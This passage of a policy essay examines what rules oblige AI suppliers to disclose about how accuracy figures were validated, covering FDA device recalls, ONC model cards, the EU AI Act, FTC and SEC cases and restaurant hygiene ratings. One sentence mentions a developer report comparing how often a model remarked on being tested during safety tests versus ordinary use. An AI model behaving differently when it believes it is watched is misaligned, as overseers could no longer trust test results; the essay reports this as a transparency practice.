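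Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the 903 devices from Windecker and colleagues' review, 43 of which had a recall. The simple recall rates look much like Lee's result. Companies recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose summaries didn't mention whether one was done.

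Most of that threefold gap disappeared in the full analysis, which accounted for more than 30 other device features. The recall rate was 1.39 times as high for devices with no information about a study as for devices with a study, and the 95% interval, 0.84 to 3.52, included no difference. The estimates for devices known to have no study imply a ratio of about 1.3. Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as one of the most significant factors. They had set a low threshold for reporting an increased risk, a probability of at least 80%.

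One reason for the smaller gap is hardware, which Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine and 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to how its AI was validated. Hardware alone could produce the whole gap only if about 57% of the devices without a study and 5% of those with one included hardware. That seems too large a difference, so hardware probably explains only part of the gap.

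The full analysis may also have removed some of the real effect. It held constant, among other features, the problems that users and manufacturers had reported after a device went on sale. If skipping a clinical study leads to wrong outputs, and wrong outputs lead to a recall, then comparing only devices with the same reported problems hides the harm caused by skipping the study. The statistical method also pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. The true association could easily lie between the two studies' results. Because the studies cover largely the same devices, the second does not independently confirm the first.

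Neither result shows that testing prevents recalls, because a careful company may both run more studies and build better devices. Publicly traded companies also made 53% of the devices in Lee's sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls, perhaps because these larger companies' products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice faults. Neither study gives the most relevant comparison, between the chance of a recall after prospective testing and the chance after retrospective testing. Lee and colleagues report an average of 2.0 recalls per device after prospective testing and 1.9 after retrospective testing, but only among devices with at least one recall.

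### What the FDA requires

The gaps in the public record follow from the law. Companies brought 97% of the 903 devices to market through the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require a prospective study in people. The older device may have had little testing, and Windecker and colleagues note that FDA rules even allow the comparison device to be one that its maker has voluntarily recalled. New drugs, by contrast, need clinical trials before approval.

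Federal regulations require a 510(k) summary to include a brief discussion of any clinical tests the company relied on and, where applicable, a description of the subjects. The summary doesn't have to indicate whether a test was retrospective, which helps explain the 259 studies of unknown design.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would improve disclosure, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes 67 pages of advice covering a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft recommends that companies document in their applications how they validated performance, and that they give users clear labelling on what the AI does and its limits.

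The FDA has not finalized the draft. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, which is for guidance the agency will publish if resources permit. Even final guidance would only be a recommendation, and a company may satisfy the FDA another way.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a related document that is final, explains how a company can get advance permission to change its AI without a new application. The company must describe the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. This is sensible for software that improves with more data, but an accuracy figure in the original summary may then describe a version no longer in use.

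### The model card for hospital software

Many prediction tools in hospital records never go through FDA review, and the most detailed American disclosure rule for them is about to end.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) is the federal office that certifies software for health records. Since January 2025, it has required developers that supply a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with their certified software to give users 31 facts about the tool. Developers have a strong reason to comply, because hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. People usually call the list of facts a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the card as covering who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and limits, its training data, how it was validated, how well it performs and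 how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

The regulation requires developers to disclose some of what a careful reader would want to know. They must report the tool's performance on test data from the same source as its training data separately from its performance on data from elsewhere. They must also say who ran the outside test, describe the patients in it, and cite any studies of whether the tool improved patients' health. These disclosures could have shown a hospital that a sepsis model's reported performance was based only on the developer's own data.

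The card has two weaknesses. A developer with no outside test can mark the entries for it as unavailable and still comply. The 31 facts also don't include whether a test was prospective or retrospective. A developer could state this when describing its outside validation, but it doesn't have to.

ONC's proposal to abolish the model card, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule is milder in most respects, removing 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still drops the model card. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the government's auditors at GAO, gives its effective date as 28 December 2026.

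*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to show users the 31 facts or keep them up to date, and that certification will no longer require them to manage the tool's risks. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A hospital that still wants the information will have to ask for it in its contract.

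Without such a rule, a tool's record may become public only if someone sues for it. Medicare is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and records from the test became public after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Doctors who send in such requests would want to know that figure, though it isn't an error rate, since the AI may have been meant to pass doubtful cases to a person.

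### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include programs that assess whether a person should get a loan, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The loan officer and the family doctor in the earlier examples could both be using a high-risk system.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. The supplier must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy that the supplier tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must include the system's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training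 and test data.

The word "expect" in Article 13 could turn out to be important because it concerns how a program will perform in the clinic, while a supplier may have tested it only on held-out photographs. If similar programs usually lose five points on new patients, reporting the held-out figure alone arguably falls short of the requirement. No court has settled this, and a supplier could reply that it has no evidence of a drop for its own program.

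The instructions don't have to state whether the test was retrospective or prospective. That information will often be in the technical documentation, which must describe the test data and procedures and include dated, signed test reports. A regulator could check by comparing the report dates with the dates of the cases. The supplier has to show this documentation to the authorities on request but doesn't have to give it to the doctor.

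The Act originally set these articles to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems such as loan programs, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards suppliers would need weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

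### Unsupported accuracy claims

Even where no rule requires companies to disclose an accuracy figure, the law restricts the figures they choose to advertise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an objective claim about a product as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for the claim when making it.

The company Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate and said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In an April 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. When independent testers tried the tool on general text, it was right 53% of the time.

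For a question with two answers, 53% accuracy is little better than a coin toss. Suppose one essay in ten is AI-written and the tool is equally accurate on AI-written and human-written essays. If it were right 98% of the time, a flagged essay would have an 84% chance of being AI-written. At 53%, the chance is 11%, barely above the 10% for essays overall. A teacher who trusted the advertisement could accuse many honest students.

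The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The order also requires the company to keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. It does not require Workado to publish how it tests its products, so the company could run a sound test and advertise the resulting percentage without describing the test.

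Still, the complaint shows why the source of the test cases matters. A model trained on academic text might do well on held-out academic text and fail on blog posts, much as Fomin's safety classifiers failed on datasets they weren't trained on. The FTC could act because the claim covered every kind of text. If the company had advertised "98% accurate on academic abstracts" and had a test to support it, the case would have been far weaker.

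FTC policy also applies to validation labels. If an advertisement claims a particular level of evidence, the company must have at least that level. A supplier that writes "prospectively validated" after testing only on old records is making a false claim, even if its accuracy figure is right. But a supplier that doesn't mention the kind of test makes no claim about it, so the policy doesn't help honest suppliers stand out.

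Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024, the Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed in a settlement to define the measure and explain how it had calculated the figure whenever it advertised one. This is close to a duty to disclose test design, but it binds only Pieces, and only when the company advertises such a figure.

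### Simulated and real records in finance

Investment law makes the clearest existing distinction between what a system would have done and what it did. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) marketing rule, which investment advisers have had to follow since November 2022, defines hypothetical performance as results that none of the adviser's actual portfolios achieved, and it expressly includes backtests.

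An adviser may advertise hypothetical results only if it meets three conditions. It must have procedures designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the finances and aims of the intended audience. It must give that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the calculation. It must also explain the risks and limitations of relying on the results, although for investors in private funds it can offer to provide this explanation instead.

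The first condition largely keeps backtests away from the public. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said advisers generally would not be able to meet that condition in advertisements to a mass audience. The other two conditions require much of the information an AI buyer would need to judge a retrospective test.

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2023, against Titan Global Capital Management, an adviser that sold its services through an app. Titan had advertised annualised returns of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. It extrapolated that figure from three weeks of trading, assuming the same performance would last all year. If returns compound, a gain of about 21% in three weeks annualises to 2,700%. Titan paid more than $1 million to settle this and other charges, without admitting or denying them.

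Real returns can also mislead if the adviser picks a flattering period. The marketing rule therefore requires advisers to show results for most portfolios over one, five and ten years, or since the portfolio began if that is more recent. AI suppliers face no equivalent rule, so they can choose which test period to report.

American rules on futures trading require anyone who presents simulated results to the public to include a prescribed warning that the results don't represent actual trading and that such programs are "designed with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight is also the main weakness of retrospective validation. It is unclear whether this warning works, since the standard warning about past returns had no detectable effect in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues.

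These rules distinguish simulated results from real ones, which is slightly different from distinguishing retrospective tests from prospective ones. Suppose an adviser publishes its trades every morning for a year without investing any money. That test is prospective, because nobody knew the outcomes when the adviser chose the trades, but the SEC would still count the results as hypothetical. The medical equivalent is a silent trial. If medical AI had a copy of the SEC rule, a silent trial would be in the same class as a test on ten-year-old photographs, even though it is much better evidence of accuracy.

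### Frontier AI laws

Three American states have passed laws governing the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The laws require these developers to publish a good deal of information, but nearly all of it is about preventing disasters.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions, with summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

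New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

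People deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice about a mole or a loan will learn little from these documents. None of the three laws requires a developer to state how often its model is right on ordinary tasks, or to explain how it obtained the scores it advertises. The summaries under SB 53 come closest, because they must cover the results of risk assessments. The OpenAI team that forecast misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 fixed its predictions before seeing the outcomes, but a developer could meet SB 53's requirement without saying whether it had done the same.

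Developers often publish more than the law requires. For example, the report on the Beam model compared how often the model mentioned being tested during safety tests with how often it did so in ordinary use, which helps readers judge whether the test results would hold in ordinary use. But developers choose which details to include, so readers can't assume a test wasn't run because a report doesn't mention it.

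### The rules compared

The table shows what each rule obliges a company to tell users, buyers or the public. It leaves out documents that only regulators see.

| Rule | An accuracy figure? | The test design? | A label of prospective or retrospective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) clearance | No | A brief account of any clinical tests the company relied on | No |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Recommended, not binding | Recommended, not binding | Not required |
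| US health IT rule, until 28 December 2026 | Yes | Partly: same-source and outside tests are separate, but outside tests may be "unavailable" | No |
| US health IT rule, from 28 December 2026 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 (high-risk systems, once in force) | Yes | Partly: how accuracy was measured and, where appropriate, information on the test data | No |
| FTC rules on advertising | No, but any figure needs evidence | No | No, but any label must be true |
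| SEC marketing rule | No, but it restricts advertised returns | Yes, for hypothetical results | No set label, but backtests must meet extra conditions |
| US futures trading rule | No | No | A set warning on simulated results |
| California SB 53 | No | Only summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Only a general safety framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Only a general safety framework | No |

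## Arguments for and against a duty to disclose how an AI was validated

None of the AI rules in that table makes a supplier tell users whether its accuracy figure came from old cases or new ones. A duty to do so could be modest. A supplier that states an accuracy figure would have to add what kind of test produced it, on how many cases, where, when and with which version. It would not have to run any new tests. The argument for such a duty has five premises:

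1. Accuracy figures from retrospective tests are usually too high.
2. Users don't correct for this unless somebody tells them.
3. Suppliers won't tell them voluntarily.
4. Users who know how a system was tested make better decisions.
5. The duty costs less than it is worth.

### How well the premises hold up

Accuracy usually falls when a system is used on data other than the data it was built on. Liu's investment strategies earned about a quarter of their backtested returns in live trading, and Fomin's safety classifiers did much worse on datasets left out of their training. But Fomin's tests all used existing data, so they show the effect of new sources of cases, not of future cases. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did about as well when tested prospectively as Epic had reported. The premise therefore has strong support if the duty covers where the test cases came from, but only moderate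 support if it covers timing alone.

It is plausible that users don't correct the figure unprompted, but this hasn't been tested. They can only allow for a weakness they don't know about by assuming the worst, but people given no record at all tend to guess an accuracy between 60% and 70%. Suppliers' reluctance to disclose is better documented, at least in medicine, where only 27% of authorised AI devices had a public summary that made clear whether the test was retrospective or prospective.

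The weakest premise in the argument for a duty is that disclosure improves decisions. The best evidence for it is the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues. When nine of the ten AIs were poor, people who saw labels for both accuracy and data quality made about three more correct decisions in every ten than people who saw only names. This effect is large, but a high-or-low label is easier to use than a description of a test, and no published experiment seems to have measured how well users judge such descriptions.

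Disclosure should take little work, because a supplier already knows how it tested its own program. But the burden on developers was one of the American government's reasons for dropping its model card. HHS, the federal health department, estimated that the proposed changes would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year. That estimate covers the whole package of proposals, so it doesn't show how long it would take to write a few lines about a test.

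The government's other reason was that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the cards had improved patient care, according to the proposal as Healthcare Dive quotes it. The requirement was then less than a year old, which is too soon to expect much evidence either way, but anyone who wants a permanent duty will eventually have to produce some.

### Why good suppliers don't simply speak up

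Economists have a classic argument, called unraveling, that no duty is needed. Suppose programs' accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and any supplier can prove its figure at no cost. If no supplier discloses, buyers expect 75%, so every supplier above 75% gains by disclosing. Buyers then expect only 62.5% from the rest, so suppliers between 62.5% and 75% disclose too. This repeats until only the worst supplier has nothing to gain from disclosing.

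Voluntary disclosure stops early if some buyers read silence charitably. Suppose half of them always assume that a silent supplier's program is average, or right 75% of the time, while the other half reason correctly. If suppliers care about buyers' average expectation, those with programs below about 67% will keep quiet, which is a third of the market. The careful buyers then expect 58% from a silent supplier and the charitable ones expect 75%. These average to about 67%, so a supplier whose program is right 67% of the time gains nothing by disclosing it.

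In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information did so because they had predicted this fairly accurately.

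Unraveling also requires that buyers can check suppliers' claims. If they can't, a supplier that used only old records can write "prospectively validated" as easily as one that waited for new patients, and the phrase soon stops being informative. Even a truthful supplier may have no prospective result to reveal, because running a test is far more expensive than describing one.

Silence is even harder to interpret when suppliers have different reasons for it. In the model in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), each firm privately knows its cost of disclosure, which is negative for firms that benefit from disclosing. A silent supplier might have a bad result, or it might just be following cautious legal advice. The paper also finds that uncertainty about these costs can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically, so voluntary disclosures need not all be favorable. But a buyer can't count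 on a particular supplier to disclose bad news.

### What happened with restaurant hygiene ratings

Restaurants are a favourable case for unraveling, because inspectors produce the ratings and anybody can look them up. Food businesses in Wales and Northern Ireland must by law display their rating, from 0 to 5, while display in England is voluntary. The Food Standards Agency, which runs the scheme, sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses in late 2025. In England, 81% of those rated 5 displayed a sticker, compared with 51% of those rated 4, 29% of those rated 3, and one of the 20 rated lower. In Wales and Northern Ireland, more than 90% of businesses displayed one, and the rate barely varied with the rating.

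So businesses with better ratings are more likely to display them, but voluntary disclosure stops well before it reaches the lowest-rated ones. Customers would also often be wrong to assume that a business without a sticker has a low rating. Based on the agency's figures, about 40% of the English businesses without one had the top rating. The true share is probably higher, because the sample deliberately included extra low-rated businesses.

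A separate audit involved visits to 413 English businesses rated between 0 and 2. Only 71 displayed a sticker, and only one of those showed the current rating. Most of the others seemed to date from an earlier inspection. An AI supplier could similarly advertise the score of a version it no longer sells, which is a good reason to require a date and a version number.

Whether compulsory ratings make food safer is a separate question. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998. They found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. This became the standard example of disclosure that works. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019)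 found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the later debates about restaurant grading they examined.

Ho and colleagues also extended the hospital data from five years to 26. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grade cards were introduced, and admissions were already falling as it faded. When they applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

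In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that foodborne illness in Los Angeles had declined relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reports that adding two earlier years of data removes the effect. The outbreak is the better explanation, because the alternative requires the cards to have cut illness about as much in counties without them as in Los Angeles.

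Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on how customers respond to inspection scores. But the original study did not favor mandatory over voluntary posting of score cards, because illness appeared to fall by about a fifth under both. Other report cards have had mixed results. Ho and colleagues cite research in which nursing home ratings had a minimal effect on patients' choices, and a study concluding that heart surgery report cards did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected their patients.

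### Objections and replies

Many users will never read the disclosure. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards. In the fund experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people did read the warning and agreed with it, but they carried on as before. Disclosure may still help if only a few people read it. If a hospital's purchasing committee rejects a badly tested program, the hospital's doctors benefit without reading the disclosure themselves. That doesn't help a family doctor who buys software on her own, and she could also misread the disclosure, as heart patients could easily misread the 84% figure on the AI fact label. Irlenbusch argues that extra information helps only if it lets people do something such as tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. That is another reason for a disclosure to give the expected drop in accuracy and not just the word "retrospective".

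Disclosure could also drive people away from good tools. Suppose a family doctor judges 80% of her patients' moles correctly, and a program that scored 90% on old photographs would judge 85% of them correctly. If she takes the 90% at face value, she overestimates the program but follows it, and her accuracy rises by five percentage points. If she reads that the test was retrospective and subtracts 15 points, she expects only 75%, ignores the program and misses that gain. If the program were really right only 75% of the time, the same disclosure would prevent a five-point drop in her accuracy.

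This objection deserves more weight than it usually gets, because in most of the experiments where the AI was better than its users, they already relied on it too little. Stating the expected drop would reduce the damage, and so would giving doctors' scores on the same photographs, which would show that most doctors score below 85%. A compulsory rule is also fairer to honest suppliers than a voluntary one, under which a supplier that discloses a retrospective test looks worse than a rival that discloses nothing.

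A supplier can satisfy the duty and still mislead, by running five silent trials and describing only the best, or by picking clinics with easy patients. The remedy for hidden trials is to make suppliers enter each test in a public register before it starts and disclose every registered test of the version on sale. Registration doesn't prevent a supplier from choosing clinics with easy patients, but if the disclosure names the clinics, an informed reader may notice.

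Developers of fast-changing models object that they will have replaced the model by the time a prospective trial is finished. But a duty to disclose only requires them to describe whatever test took place, so a supplier with only retrospective results would say so. Some prospective trials can also be quick. If a program is about 90% accurate, about 385 cases are enough to measure its accuracy to within three percentage points. Fifty clinics that each photograph eight moles a week would collect that many in a week, though they would then have to wait for the laboratory results. The objection is fair for a program that predicts whether a cancer will return within five years, because a trial would have to follow patients for that long.

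The last worry is that suppliers could use disclosure to shift blame. A supplier could disclose that it tested its program almost entirely on pale skin, then point to that sentence when a doctor misses a cancer on dark skin. Irlenbusch lists blame shifting among the ways people and organisations misuse AI, and recommends that responsibility go with authority and expertise. A law could provide that disclosing a limitation doesn't excuse the supplier from harm it could have foreseen. Some responsibility should still move to a doctor who knew about the limitation and ignored it. Liability law would have to determine how much.

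### Cheaper kinds of prospective evidence

There are several cheaper options between a test on old records and a full trial. One is silent running, in which a hospital connects the program to its systems but hides the answers from doctors, so nobody's care changes. This is uncomfortable if the program spots a cancer that the doctor has missed. One solution is to reveal each answer once the doctor has recorded her own diagnosis, which also lets the hospital compare the two directly.

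Time-stamped predictions are even cheaper. The supplier saves its predictions in a file, computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and gives the fingerprint to an independent party. Changing even one prediction would change the fingerprint, so anyone can check that the supplier didn't edit the file after learning the outcomes. This suits sport, elections and markets, where the outcomes are public. But a supplier could submit fingerprints for ten different files and publish only the file that turned out most accurate, so the independent party should also report how many it received.

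Monitoring after release tests the exact version in use on the patients it is used for, but someone has to check the moles the program cleared to find any cancers it missed. Suppose the program clears 900 moles and a specialist examines 90 of them, chosen at random. If she finds one cancer, the best estimate is that the program missed about ten among the 900, but the true number could plausibly be anything from one to more than 50. To get a useful estimate, a clinic would need a year or two of such checks, or several clinics would have to pool their results.

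### Alternatives to disclosure

With independent certification, a specialist judges the evidence instead of users. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which buyers paid considerably more for quality that a credible third party had verified. The certifier then has to decide how much to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers this question for outside assessors who work inside the companies developing the most advanced models. If their findings stay private, developers may be more willing to let them in, but outsiders can't judge the review and the developer faces no public pressure to fix anything. Announcing only that a review took place isn't much better. A standard rating would let readers compare developers if the assessments were similar enough. The paper also describes a fuller form of disclosure, in which the developer gets a limited time to correct factual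 errors and request redactions, while the assessors keep control of the report.

If a program that assesses moles came with a certificate but not the underlying figures, a doctor who is right 80% of the time couldn't tell whether the program is better than she is. The certificate would therefore be a poor substitute for disclosure. Certification works better as a check on what the supplier discloses.

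Requiring a minimum of evidence before sale would protect even people who never read disclosures. Regulators already require clinical trials of new drugs, and could require, for example, one prospective test at an outside site before a supplier may sell a diagnostic program. The market experiment suggests that this could be as valuable as disclosure, because removing most of the bad products helped about as much as labelling them all perfectly. People who saw only accuracy figures when three of the ten AIs were poor did about as well as people who saw both labels when nine were poor. The requirement would cause delay and expense, especially for small companies and for tools for rare diseases, where finding 385 cases could take years.

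A narrower duty would require companies to send the full test report only to expert buyers, such as a hospital's specialists. This is a sensible response to the evidence that clinicians don't read labels, and companies may reveal more to a buyer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. But it doesn't help those without such specialists, including patients and small practices.

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, develops this approach into "evidence clauses", in which the supplier of a clinical AI makes three promises. The first is reliability, meaning that when the program reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. The second is to state which patients the program is for and show that it works across the relevant groups. The third is that the program will signal uncertainty when a case is unlike its training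 data. The supplier produces the evidence, and the health system's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it, then check again every year and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. If performance has moved materially from the level validated at deployment, they can require retraining, investigate the cause or suspend the program.

The main advantage over a label is that something happens when the figures turn out to be wrong. Kelly leaves the thresholds to each health system, so a hospital would have to set its own. For a program with a validated accuracy of 90%, the hospital might agree to investigate if 172 or fewer of the next 200 answers are right. A program that was still 90% accurate would fail that check about 4% of the time, while one that had slipped to 85% would fail about two-thirds of the time.

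The proposal has two gaps. Kelly describes the promises as a professional compact that does not define liability, so a supplier that breaks one may owe the hospital nothing. The framework also does not require the original validation to be prospective. Its worked example, a program that screens patients for mental health treatment, relies on a secondary analysis of records from 1,068 patients of a Danish online clinic. A hospital could easily close both gaps in its purchase contract.

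### Two disclosures for the same program

Suppose the mole program's supplier could truthfully print either of these statements. The first is based on the old photographs:

> Clinically validated. 90% accurate.

The second describes a newer test:

> Version 3.2 was right about 534 of 600 moles (89%) in a prospective test between March and June 2026. We recorded every answer before anyone knew the diagnosis, and clinic staff did not see the answers. The program found 135 of 150 cancers and cleared 399 of 450 harmless moles. Family doctors had referred all the patients to two skin clinics in Leeds, which supplied none of our training photographs. Only 18 of the moles were on dark skin. We have run no other prospective test of this version.

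The federal model card already includes some of this information, such as known risks and the external validation process, according to *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The date, the timing of the test and the number of other tests would be new to the card.

The family doctor can infer very little from the first statement. She estimates the program's accuracy at only 75%, as with any unchecked claim of 90%. That is below her own accuracy, so she should ignore the program.

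The second statement gives a lower figure, but it should persuade her to follow the AI. Patients at a skin clinic differ from hers, so suppose she allows for a difference of five percentage points either way. The 600 cases then count for as much as about 37 of her own patients, and her estimate rises to about 83%.

She can also work out how likely an alarm is to be correct. At the skin clinics, where a quarter of the moles were cancerous, 73% of the program's alarms were correct. If only one in 20 of the moles she photographs is cancerous, about 29% of its alarms will be correct. The program missed one cancer in ten, so she should still refer a mole that worries her even if the program clears it. She should also be wary of using it on dark skin, because even if it was right about all 18 moles on dark skin in the test, its true accuracy on such moles could be as low as 81%.

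Most doctors won't do these sums, and some won't read past the first line, so that line should be the most informative: "89% right on 600 new patients' moles at two skin clinics, spring 2026, version 3.2."
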